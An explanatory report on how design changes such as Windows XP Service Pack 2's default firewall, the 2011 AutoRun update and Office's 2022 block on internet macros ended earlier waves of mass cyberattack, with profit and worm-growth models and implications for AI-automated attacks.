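# How changes in system design ended earlier waves of mass cyberattack, and what they suggest about AI-automated attack

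## What is an architectural change, and how can it end an attack wave?

A mass cyberattack is an attempt to break into a very large number of computers or online accounts with the same tools. Several kinds have spread widely since the late 1990s. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, travelled over networks and on USB sticks. Criminals hid malicious macros, which are small programs, inside Microsoft Office documents. Exploit kits attacked browsers when people opened a web page. All three declined after software makers changed what their products allow, but credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on one site after another, continues. How far the changes caused the declines matters now because AI reduces the skill, cost and time an attack takes, as Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*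 (Schneier on Security, 2025).

### What a mass attack needs

A mass attack relies on something that millions of machines share. Often this is a flaw, an error that lets an outsider do what the software's maker never intended. Code that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants is called an exploit. The shared element can also be a permissive feature, which works as designed but is as useful to attackers as to ordinary users. Because copies of a program are alike, a method that works on one machine works on most. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) quotes experts who wrote in 2003 that worms had to guess little about their targets, since "nearly all computers have the same vulnerabilities". In January of that year, the SQL Slammer worm had reached essentially every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes.

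The attacker also needs tools that keep working without fresh effort. An industrialized attack uses the same tools against very many targets, so each extra target adds almost no work or expense. A wave is a period when one such method causes a large share of infections or break-ins.

Attackers also have to make money from initial access, the first foothold in a victim's system, which earns nothing by itself. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains why this is harder than it looks. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible payment and sends on an irreversible one. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers at most. Because stolen passwords are plentiful, the supply of mules is what limits this kind of theft. Criminals who instead sold infected computers in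 bulk got roughly $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed markets, or 10 to 18 cents each.

### Changing the system or catching the attack

An architectural change alters what a system permits so that it removes something the attack needs, whether or not anyone notices the attack. Detection, by contrast, requires recognising an attack or a malicious file and then blocking or removing it. A patch repairs one flaw. Arresting the people behind an attack leaves every machine as open to attack as before.

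SQL injection, an old way of attacking websites, shows how the technical remedies differ. A badly written site pastes the text a visitor typed into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as an instruction. Filtering out suspicious text is detection, and it fails when an attacker finds a wording the filter misses. Repairing the one faulty page is a patch, and the next page may have the same fault. If the site's code always uses parametrized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, the text never becomes an instruction, whatever its wording. The *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary commitment that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers to makers of business software, recommends these queries as a way to remove a whole class of flaws. The pledge treats that goal separately from quicker patching and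 from the logs that help customers find intruders.

Patching also depends on somebody having found the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw for which no patch exists when someone first exploits it. Even after a patch is published, many owners install it late. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic on one of its models, attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, meaning flaws that are known but not yet widely patched. An architectural change can stop exploits even for undiscovered flaws, provided those exploits all rely on what the change removed.

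How well a change works depends largely on who gets it. A default is the setting a user has without choosing anything, and a protection that is off by default helps only the people who find it and turn it on. In their guidance, CISA and partner agencies call a product secure by default if it is safe "out of the box" with little or no configuration, which moves the work from customers to manufacturers. But a new default doesn't protect copies that never receive it. The installed base is all the copies of a product in use, including old versions, and it can take years to turn over. Another problem is a fallback, which is an older, weaker way in that still works after the maker adds a stronger one.

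### The attacker's accounts

Herley's starting condition is that a criminal who wants money must gain more on average than the attack costs, counting the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. For an industrialized attack the condition can take this form:

profit = N·p·v − F − c·N

Here N is the number of targets, p the share of them on which the attack succeeds, v the value of each victim to the attacker, F the fixed cost of tools and infrastructure, and c the cost of each extra target. The figures below are hypothetical.

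| Case | Victims | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: N = 1,000,000, p = 0.001, v = $20, F = $5,000, c = $0.005 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Detection raises F to $7,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| A design change cuts p to 0.0002 | 200 | $4,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 |

The same formula, rearranged, is profit = N·(p·v − c) − F. Initially, each target brings in 2 cents on average and costs half a cent, which leaves 1.5 cents. If detection forces the attackers to keep rewriting their tools, they spend another $2,000, which they can recover by attacking about 133,000 more machines. After the design change, each target brings in 0.4 cents on average but still costs 0.5, so the attackers lose money per target and a bigger campaign increases the loss.

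This result depends on the numbers chosen. Detection that pushed F above $15,000 would also make this attack unprofitable, and a filter that blocks most malicious files lowers p for as long as it works. But attackers can alter a file until the filter misses it, whereas altering a file can't restore a feature that has been removed from the system.

The value of a victim matters just as much. If the attackers could only resell infected machines at 18 cents each, the original 1,000 victims would bring in $180 and the attack would never have started. If they could extort $200 from each victim, the 200 victims left after the design change would bring in $40,000, for a profit of $30,000. So a change that ends one wave may fail against a later one that uses the same method but earns more from each victim.

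The formula also gives a rough idea of how widely a new default has to spread to end a wave. Suppose the default makes the attack impossible on machines that have it and changes nothing on the rest. Then p falls to 0.0002 once 80 per cent of machines have the default, but the attack in the example already stops being profitable at 50 per cent. A wave can therefore end while many machines are still vulnerable. Attackers who can pick out the old machines can still profit if enough of them remain. They would lose $2,000 with 200,000 old machines left, but make $25,000 with two million.

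### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, disputes the traditional rule in computer security that a defender must block every possible attack because the attacker will use whichever way in remains. If the rule held, closing off one method would barely help. Herley argues that it cannot describe two billion internet users, who would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one. The rule also cannot explain how most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

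Herley's alternative starts from how an attack's cost grows with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets. Worms and bulk email scams come close. In the worked example, doubling the targets raises the cost from $10,000 to $15,000, and a smaller c would bring the example closer to Herley's condition. The cost of a non-scalable, or targeted, attack rises in proportion to the number of victims, usually because someone has to work on each one.

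Dinei Florêncio and Herley gave an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. They conclude that a mass attacker faces "a sum-of-effort rather than a weakest-link defense". The attack must be profitable across the whole population, and one careless user isn't enough to make it so.

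Targeted attackers therefore have to choose their victims well. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that they need victims of well above average value and a way to identify them. Few people qualify. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 per cent. His later paper treats picking out these victims as a statistical problem. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Even with decades of medical data, a mammogram flags women who have breast cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who do not.

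If this is right, an architectural change can be worth making even though it leaves other ways in. According to Herley, scalable methods are a minority of all attack methods and they reach everyone, so losing one hurts the criminals who depend on it. It may be enough for the change to make attackers work on each target again, even if break-ins remain possible. Herley's example of turning a scalable attack into a non-scalable one is address space layout randomization, which arranges a program's memory differently each time, so that an exploit written for one fixed arrangement no longer works everywhere.

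Herley limits this argument to attackers who want money, and SQL Slammer's author earned nothing from the worm. It carried no malicious payload, yet Healey, who then worked at an investment bank, counted millions of dollars in damage there alone. A vandal or a government may accept a loss that would stop a thief. The argument also depends on research on a victim taking a person's time, an assumption that AI weakens.

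### Hard barriers and friction

A hard barrier makes an attack step impossible unless the barrier has a flaw. Friction only makes the step slower, more expensive or more tedious. In the formula, friction raises F or c, while a hard barrier pushes p towards zero on the machines that have it. Against human attackers the two can have the same effect, because tedious work costs wages and many people give up.

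Carlini and colleagues write that protections which rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against attackers who use language models, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to hold up better. Their examples include a rule that memory may hold either data a program can change or instructions it can run, but not both at once, and randomizing the memory layout of the operating system's core. The second is less clear-cut because, as they acknowledge, a separate flaw that reveals the layout undoes the protection. Many protections fall between the two categories, and an architectural change may supply either kind.

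### What "ended" means, and what would show the cause

People who write that a kind of attack has ended may mean that there are fewer attempts, fewer infections, or less total harm. One of these can fall without the others. Attempts require so few resources that old worms may keep trying for years to infect machines that are no longer vulnerable. Infections by one method can fall while total harm stays level if attackers switch to another method or target when one is blocked, which is called displacement.

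Total harm matters most but is the hardest to measure. Herley reports that widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses rest on bad statistics and are wrong by orders of magnitude. Counts of reported flaws are no substitute, because CISA warns that they may rise for a while as a result of a manufacturer improving its security. The best available evidence is usually the number of infections by a single attack method, which supports claims only about that method.

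A fall in attacks after a design change is not enough to show that the change caused it. The timing also has to match when the change reached people's machines, which may be long after it was announced. If attacks began to fall before then, something else must explain at least part of the decline. A slow rollout should also produce a slow fall.

A comparison group helps a great deal in identifying why infections fell. If infections drop on machines that received the change but stay high on older versions over the same months, arrests or a general loss of interest among criminals cannot easily explain the difference. The comparison is never perfect, because people who run old software often skip other precautions too, which can exaggerate the change's effect. It can also understate the effect, because criminals may drop an attack once it stops paying, which makes unprotected machines safer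 as well.

Rival explanations for a decline in attacks are hardest to rule out when several things changed at once. Healey describes three changes in the years after the great worms. Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months while it retrained 8,500 employees to write more secure software. A growing security industry gave companies layered defences. Criminals and intelligence agencies became more professional and took up quieter intrusions that relied on deception. Each of these changes could have reduced the number of worms, and we cannot tell which of them did just by comparing the number before and after.

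How attackers behave after a change is also evidence of its effect. If the same groups switch to a new method within weeks, the change probably hurt them, even if victims overall are no better off. If the groups disappear after a police raid while the old method still works on most machines, the arrests are the more likely cause.

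## Did default firewalls and the end of AutoRun stop the worms?

Between January 2003 and May 2004, three worms, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser, spread across the internet to Windows computers without their owners opening or clicking on anything. A lull followed. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default. The evidence that this update caused the lull is weaker than it looks. There is much better evidence for the effect of a less famous change, which stopped Windows from automatically running programs off USB sticks. That change reached some versions of Windows and not others, so the two groups can be compared.

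### How the three worms spread

Each worm used a flaw in a program that runs in the background and waits for messages from other computers. With some flaws in such programs, a single message from a stranger can take over the machine, which then sends the same message to others. Microsoft had published a patch before each outbreak.

Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and used a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues traced its speed to its simplicity. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte message, and an infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection and wait for an answer at each address, and the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer's total doubled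 every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to the same team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003).

Slammer's traffic alone knocked out part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's messages, which relieved the networks but saved hardly any machines, because Slammer had infected nearly all the vulnerable ones long before.

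Blaster began spreading on 11 August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft published the patch. It used a flaw in the remote procedure call system, which lets one Windows computer run a task on another. Blaster needed a two-way connection, so at first the number of infected computers doubled only about every nine minutes. But the flaw was in Windows itself, so far more machines had it. Matthew Braverman, a program manager at Microsoft, wrote in 2005 that Blaster had copied itself to more computers than any other malicious program in history. Sasser followed in spring 2004, using a flaw in LSASS, the part of Windows that checks log-ins.

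### What Service Pack 2 changed

Windows XP had a firewall from the start, but it was off by default. Turning it on meant running a wizard or finding the right folder, which "proved too difficult for many users", according to *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to Service Pack 2 (Andersen and Abella, 2004). Service Pack 2 turned the firewall on for every network connection, on new computers and on old ones that installed the update. The firewall drops incoming messages that aren't part of an exchange the computer started, so a worm's message never reaches the program with the flaw. The firewall doesn't need to recognise the worm to block it, which makes it an architectural change in the sense used here.

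The update also closed a gap at start-up, when the network used to come on before the firewall did. Programs that needed to accept incoming connections could still do so if an administrator added them to a list of exceptions. If the owner of a home machine turned on file sharing, the firewall allowed access to the shared files only from other computers on the local network.

Behind the firewall, Windows began to reject remote procedure calls from unidentified callers, the kind of call Blaster had relied on. Microsoft exempted calls that arrived through "named pipes", an older channel, because too many existing programs needed it. Sasser came in through a named pipe, so only the firewall was left to keep out a worm of that kind. Service Pack 2 also limited how many unanswered outgoing connection attempts a machine could have open at once, to slow any worm that got in.

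Installation also encouraged people to turn on automatic updates. Microsoft said that their use had risen by 320 per cent since the launch, according to *Sasser* (Naraine, 2005), an article on the worm's first anniversary. Any judgement of the firewall has to take this into account, because the two defences reached people's machines together.

### How much a firewall slows a worm

Andersen and Abella claimed that a firewall turned on by default would have greatly reduced Blaster's impact, even on unpatched machines.

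The internet of 2003 had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. Suppose that V of them belong to vulnerable machines that a stranger's message can reach, and that I of those machines are already infected. Each infected machine sends s messages a second to random addresses. The chance that a message lands on a vulnerable machine that is still clean is (V − I)/2^32, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate

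dI/dt = s·I·(V − I)/2^32

At the start I is tiny compared with V, and the growth is close to exponential, with a rate of

r = sV/2^32

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. Growth slows later because more and more messages go to machines that already have the worm, and it stops when I reaches V.

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that r is about 0.08 per second. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses. If V is 75,000, then s is about 4,700 messages a second from each infected machine, close to the average of about 4,000 that they measured. The two figures would match if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable. That is plausible because the recorded total was a lower bound. Mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept some infected machines from ever contacting the researchers' sensors.

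Now suppose that firewalls had hidden 95 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

| | All 75,000 reachable | 95 per cent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the start | 8.5 seconds | 170 seconds |
| Time from one infected machine to half of those reachable | 2.3 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Largest possible number of infections | 75,000 | 3,750 |

The worm spreads twenty times more slowly but still takes less than an hour to infect nearly every machine it can reach. It can't infect more than 3,750 machines, however, so the firewall limits the damage much more than it stops the spread.

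A worm dies out only if it loses machines faster than it gains them. With owners taking a day on average to clean an infected computer, Slammer would have died out only if fewer than 11 vulnerable machines had been reachable on the whole internet. Blaster spread more slowly, so it would have been easier to stop. Once people started cleaning up after it, its numbers halved about every 12 hours. Hiding 95 per cent of its targets would have stretched its doubling time from nine minutes to three hours, still too fast for the cleanup to keep up, but hiding about 99 per cent would have been enough. This estimate is rough, because Blaster scanned addresses in sequence rather than at random.

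The Slammer figures are also hypothetical because many of the worm's victims were database servers, which exist to accept requests from other machines and would not have been covered by a firewall on Windows XP. The limit on outgoing connections would not have helped either, since Slammer didn't open any. The limit would have lowered s for a worm like Blaster, but only on machines with Service Pack 2, which Blaster had the most trouble infecting.

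### Blaster two years on, and the problem of Sasser

In 2005 Microsoft's free removal tool, sent out with its monthly updates, was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day. In *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Naraine (2005) reported Braverman's breakdown of the removals by Windows version. The original Windows XP accounted for 79 per cent and Service Pack 1 for 21 per cent, with almost none on Service Pack 2. Braverman was surprised to see any on Service Pack 2 and thought other malware, arriving by email for example, had probably put them there.

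The result is consistent with the new defaults having worked, but doesn't prove that they did. Service packs include earlier patches, so every machine with Service Pack 2 also had the repair for the flaw that Blaster used, and would have been safe from Blaster even with its firewall off. The percentages are also shares of all removals, which can't be converted into infection rates without knowing how many computers ran each version. The original XP and Service Pack 1 both had the flaw and left the firewall off, so the gap between them must come from how many people used each version and how careful they were about patching. Those differences could also explain part of the gap between Service Pack 1 and Service Pack 2.

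Sasser is a bigger problem for the firewall explanation. It arrived about three months before Service Pack 2, when the firewall was still off by default, but recovery took only five days, compared with 38 for Blaster. Debby Fry Wilson, a director at Microsoft's Security Response Center, gave those figures in 2005 and credited better emergency procedures. Within a week, Microsoft also helped the police arrest the person who had released Sasser. Wilson told Naraine that the company had recognized beforehand that a worm could exploit the flaw, and had pressed customers to install the patch.

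This much faster recovery happened without the new firewall default. Microsoft did tell customers during the outbreak to switch on a firewall, so firewalls may have helped even then, but people had to act on the advice. Sasser may also have been a less effective worm. Two outbreaks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Wilson gave some of the credit for the quiet year that followed to the default firewall, along with automatic updates, which 200 million customers were using by then, and greater awareness of antivirus software. Others whom Naraine interviewed for the anniversary were not persuaded. One industry analyst called the lull a coincidence. Marc Maiffret of eEye Digital Security, a company that looked for flaws in Windows, pointed out that there had been only about five major worms in five years. If such worms turn up at random about once a year, the chance of a year without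 one is about 37 per cent, so one quiet year is weak evidence that anything had changed.

In the year after Sasser, Microsoft still issued 32 critical bulletins for flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the victim. Maiffret thought criminals had reason to avoid worms, because a big outbreak frightens people into patching machines that the criminals could otherwise have broken into quietly. He expected far fewer worms in future but did not credit Microsoft's defences for this. On this evidence, Service Pack 2 probably made worms less destructive, but we don't know how much of the lull it caused.

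### AutoRun

The evidence on USB worms is better. AutoRun started a program when someone inserted a disc or drive, following instructions in a small file stored there. Software companies used it to launch installers from CDs. A worm could write the same kind of file to every USB stick plugged into an infected computer, and the next computer the stick was plugged into might then run the worm. Some versions of Windows showed a menu first, so worms added an entry that looked like the ordinary option to open the folder.

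In April 2009, Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would ignore AutoRun instructions on USB drives but still follow them on CDs and DVDs (Microsoft, *AutoRun changes in Windows 7*). On 25 August it offered the same change for XP and Vista, but only as a download that owners had to look for (Microsoft, *Autorun* blog archive). AutoRun worms kept spreading, and by early 2011 XP users were nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch one (Prince, 2011, *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms*).

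Some of that gap may just reflect more careful owners. But on 8 February 2011 Microsoft began sending the change to XP and Vista through Windows Update, which gave existing owners a new default without any change in their habits. More than 500 million computers installed it that year, according to Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011) in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*.

Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports how much infections fell on the updated versions, and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* covers the two versions that the update did not affect.

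| Windows version | When the change arrived | AutoRun-malware infections, January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | Automatically, February 2011 | Down 62 per cent |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Automatically, February 2011 | Down 68 per cent |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Automatically, February 2011 | Down 82 per cent |
| XP Service Pack 2 | No automatic update, as support had ended | Little change |
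| Windows 7 | Built in | Little change |

Windows 7 is the less informative of the two comparison groups because it had few of these infections to begin with. For example, between early and mid-2011, the removal tool's count of Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun, fell by 2.7 computers per thousand scans on XP Service Pack 3 but by only 0.1 on Windows 7. XP Service Pack 2 is the better comparison. It was old and widely infected, so a decline with some other cause should have shown up there too.

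Infections on XP Service Pack 2 might have dropped a little in any case, because computers that stop catching a worm also stop spreading it. Microsoft noticed that attempted infections also fell on machines its antivirus products already protected, which the company's Holly Stewart called a "secondhand smoke" effect. Since infections on Service Pack 2 hardly changed, the effect there must have been small, perhaps because people with old machines mostly swapped USB sticks with each other.

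Published figures for the fall differ mainly because they use different starting points. The table starts in January 2011. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) compares May 2011 with the whole of 2010 and reports falls of 59 per cent for XP and 74 per cent for Vista, without separating the service packs. If the XP figure includes machines still on Service Pack 2, those machines would have made the reported fall smaller.

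The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* gives a third version, in which infections fell by 78 per cent, from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to a little over 400,000 in May 2011. But that period starts eight months before the update. If infections fell by 62 to 70 per cent after January, January's total must have been about 1.1 to 1.3 million, and a third to a half of the drop from the peak had already happened. The peak seems to have been unusual, however. The percentage fall is similar whether it is measured against January 2011 or against 2010 as a whole, which suggests that January was an ordinary month by 2010's standards. The 62 to 82 per cent range is therefore a fairer measure of the update's effect than the fall from the peak.

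These numbers count computers with malware that could spread through AutoRun, often as one of several methods. Adam Shostack, who worked on the update at Microsoft, admitted that the company didn't know how many of them had caught it that way. Faulhaber and colleagues estimated AutoRun's share by dividing each malware family's infections equally among its known methods of spreading, which attributed 43 per cent of the infections they analysed to AutoRun. The equal split is a guess. The falls after February suggest that AutoRun had caused most of the infections by families that used it. Closing one route can also cut infections by more than that route's own share, because each infection it prevents would have led to others.

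The worms did not disappear from USB sticks. Microsoft's antivirus products, which also count the attacks they block, detected generic AutoRun worms on 3.72 million computers in the first quarter of 2011 and 3.68 million in the second, a fall of only about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the update arrived in the middle of the first quarter, and it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's remark that attempts fell at once. Still, many infected sticks were evidently being plugged into machines where they could now do less.

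Microsoft left AutoRun working on CDs and DVDs, and some USB sticks can appear to the computer as a CD drive, but Shostack knew of no malware that exploited this exception. Instead, several malware families that had abused AutoRun began exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. Microsoft had patched that flaw in August 2010, but attackers' use of it rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011.

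USB malware has also persisted. In 2022 Microsoft's *Raspberry Robin worm part of larger ecosystem facilitating pre-ransomware activity* linked a worm that began on USB drives to groups that prepare ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft warns of USB malware that drains crypto wallets* (2026) passes on advice to turn off AutoRun and stop Windows from opening shortcut files on removable drives. The 2011 change ended most infections by one method, but people still plug in USB drives and open the files on them.

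### Conficker, Mirai and WannaCry

Three later outbreaks show how far these defences reached. Conficker appeared in late 2008, four years after Service Pack 2, and infected millions of Windows computers. It could spread through a flaw in Windows, through AutoRun on USB sticks and shared network drives, and by guessing passwords. On a typical home computer, the default firewall blocked attacks on the flaw. The worm could spread much more easily inside companies, where administrators opened the firewall so that machines could share files.

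The pattern of infections is consistent with this. In the second quarter of 2011, Conficker was the most common malware family on company computers, found on 15.8 per cent of those that reported any detection. By then it had dropped out of the top ten on other computers.

Conficker also outlived AutoRun. Microsoft (2012) counted 1.7 million systems with Conficker in the last quarter of 2011, ten months after the automatic update. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker worm remains ongoing threat* reports that 92 per cent of the infections came through weak or stolen passwords and 8 per cent through unpatched systems. That leaves none for AutoRun, so the update had apparently worked. The equal split may also have been far off, since it attributed only a quarter of Conficker's infections to password guessing. The update closed two of Conficker's methods, but the worm survived because a third was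 enough inside company networks. Even there it was declining. McRee (2013) noted in *Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report (SIRv14) released* that the share of company computers reporting it fell by 37 per cent between 2011 and the second half of 2012.

In 2016, Mirai infected several hundred thousand internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set user names and passwords at random addresses. That October, its operators used infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and much of the American web became hard to reach. The manufacturers had shipped these devices with remote log-in switched on and the same password on every unit. Microsoft's safer defaults didn't protect them because Mirai didn't depend on Windows. A new kind of product had again created a large population of identical machines that attackers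 could reach over the internet.

WannaCry is the strongest evidence against the view that default firewalls ended network worms. In May 2017 it encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom for each. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Windows had come with its firewall on for more than a decade, but where owners had opened file sharing, to the internet or only within an office network, the firewall let the worm's messages through with the legitimate ones.

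Still, WannaCry infected far fewer computers than the millions Blaster reached, even though the internet had many times more computers by then. The growth formula predicts such a drop if firewalls had hidden most of the vulnerable machines. But firewalls can't fully explain it, because a security researcher registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, and once the address existed, most copies stopped spreading.

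## Why did Office macro malware last so long, and what ended it?

Firewalls let email through, and people open the documents attached to it. From 1995 to the early 2020s, attackers hid malicious macros in those documents, apart from a lull of about ten years in the middle. Over the same period, Microsoft made several changes to how easily macros could run, one of which helped the attackers.

### Documents that run programs

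A macro automates repeated work, such as reformatting a monthly report. Since 1997 most Office macros have used Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a programming language that can also download files and start other programs. In *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence*, Lagadec (2019) warned that letting a macro run is "exactly as dangerous" as launching an unknown program.

Macros did not have to be so powerful. Lotus 1-2-3, a rival spreadsheet, also had macros but never had a virus problem. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999) attributes this to Lotus's simple macro language, which could reach files only through the program's menus, so a user would have seen the infection happen on screen.

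For mass email, a macro was also more dependable than an exploit. Dormann (2016) pointed out in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* that an exploit may work only on certain versions of Windows or Office. Macros ran on nearly every copy of Office, and Microsoft had no flaw to patch. By about 2012, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), most people had heard many times not to run programs that came by email. A Word document looked safer, and its macro needed only a few lines to fetch the real malware from the attacker's server.

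### From Concept to the quiet decade

Researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first macro virus in December 1994 as a demonstration. Concept, the first to spread among the public, appeared in the summer of 1995. It did little harm but reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections by late 1997. Microsoft responded by adding a macro warning to Word 7.0a, the first of its programs to have one built in, according to Virus Bulletin.

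In 1999 the Melissa virus spread widely despite a clear warning in Word 97 that macros could be harmful. To be infected, victims had to open an email attachment and permit macros. The first confirmed reports came on Friday 26 March, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to CERT/CC (1999), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Enough people ignored the warning for Melissa to spread. Once running, it lowered Word's security settings so that no warning would appear next time, then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in each of the victim's Outlook address books. If each victim sent out 50 copies, the number of infections could keep growing as long as more than one recipient in 50 let the virus run. Even if 97 per cent had refused, each victim would have infected 1.5 others on average, ignoring people who received it twice.

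Office 2000 made it easier to open documents safely, because clicking "OK" on its warning opened them with macros off. According to Lagadec, Office 2000, XP and 2003 also disabled macros by default if they had no digital signature to identify their author. Macro viruses slowly declined after 2001. Szappanos (2014), who works at the security company Sophos, wrote in *VBA is not dead!* that by 2014 they had been "practically extinct" for five years, and gave most of the credit to improvements in Office. The slow decline fits Lagadec's estimate that changes to Office took two or three years to reach everyone at the time.

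There are other explanations for the decline. Molyett's *Macro Intruders Sneaking Past Office* credits users, who had learned to turn macros off. Check Point Research credits a change in the attackers: once crime became a business, criminals wanted to record keystrokes and steal card details, and thought VBA too limited for that. A macro can download a program that does both, but their mistaken belief may still have kept them away. The decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the return of macros in 2014 provides more evidence.

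### "Enable Content"

| Office version | What the user saw | How a macro could run |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | A clear warning before the document opened | Choose "Enable Macros" |
| 2000 to 2003 | A warning whose "OK" button left macros off | Change the security settings, unless the macro was signed |
| 2007 | A bar above the document, leading to a window that described the risk | Open the window, select "Enable this content", click "OK" |
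| 2010 and 2013 | A bar above the document | Click "Enable Content" |

Dormann called the Office 2010 design "a step backwards" because the only obvious option it gave users was the dangerous one. Office described the risk only if the user clicked the words "Macros have been disabled", which did not look like a link. Dormann noticed the description only when his article was nearly finished.

The bar also appeared above a document that the user could already see, so attackers could use the whole page to persuade the user to click. Szappanos examined 74 malicious documents from campaigns that began in January 2014. One contained a blurred transaction report, instructions for enabling macros to read it, and an arrow pointing to the right spot on the screen. Lifehacker Australia reported that Sophos found macros in 6 per cent of the document-based attacks it detected in June 2014 and in 28 per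 cent in July. By March 2016, 98 per cent of the Office-related threats that Microsoft's filter for business customers detected used macros, according to the company's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016).

So macro malware faded after Office made macros harder to run and came back after Office made them easier to run. That pattern counts against user awareness as the main reason for the quiet decade, because people had presumably not forgotten what they had learned. But nearly four years passed between Office 2010 and the revival. Slow upgrades could explain the delay, or criminals may have taken that long to rediscover macros. Office 2010 also introduced Protected View, which opens downloaded files in an isolated mode. This made exploits harder to use and may have pushed attackers towards macros. Check Point Research instead calls Protected View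 the final blow to the old macro viruses, but those viruses had already been rare for years by 2010.

A prompt of this kind is friction. It delays the macro but leaves in place everything the attack needs, and the victim does the extra work. The attacker can design one persuasive page and send it to a million people. In the profit formula, this slightly raises the fixed cost F and restores much of the success rate p lost to the prompt.

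### A block that administrators had to turn on

In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators of Office 2016 a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, and in October it added the setting to Office 2013. The setting was off by default. Where administrators turned it on, an employee who followed the instructions in a malicious document saw a notice that the company had blocked the macro, with no button to enable it.

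Few employees would have missed macros. Dormann gave the example of a company with 10,000 staff where only ten people, all in finance, need them. But somebody had to identify those ten and then change the setting. Home users had no administrator to do this, and even now Microsoft offers policies for controlling macros only with the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not the edition for smaller businesses.

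The optional block did not end the wave. Lagadec reported in late 2019 that the criminals behind Emotet, one family of malware, were still sending hundreds of thousands of emails with macros every day. He thought VBA had too many legitimate uses for Microsoft to remove it, so he proposed splitting it. Macros that only changed the document, as most legitimate ones do, would run freely. Those that started programs or issued system commands would need a signature or extra permission. This would have been closer to a hard barrier than any prompt. Microsoft chose instead to judge macros by where the file came from.

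### How the 2022 block works

The block relies on a label called Mark of the Web, which began as an Internet Explorer feature for saved web pages. Wixey describes in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?* how Microsoft later extended it to browser downloads and email attachments. Windows attaches a small hidden record to the file, with a number for the zone it came from: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, only files from zones 3 and 4 get the mark.

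When someone opens a marked file that contains macros, current subscription versions of Office make a series of checks, which Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out:

1. If the file is in a folder designated as a trusted location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer already trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
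4. If the user enabled macros in this same file before the change, they run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Only the last step is new. Previously, a file that reached this point opened with an "Enable Content" button. Now the user sees a red bar with a "Learn More" button, which leads to a page about the tricks attackers use. Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked* warns, for example, that no legitimate company will make people open an Excel file to cancel an order. To run the macro anyway, the user must save the file, find it in Windows, open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".

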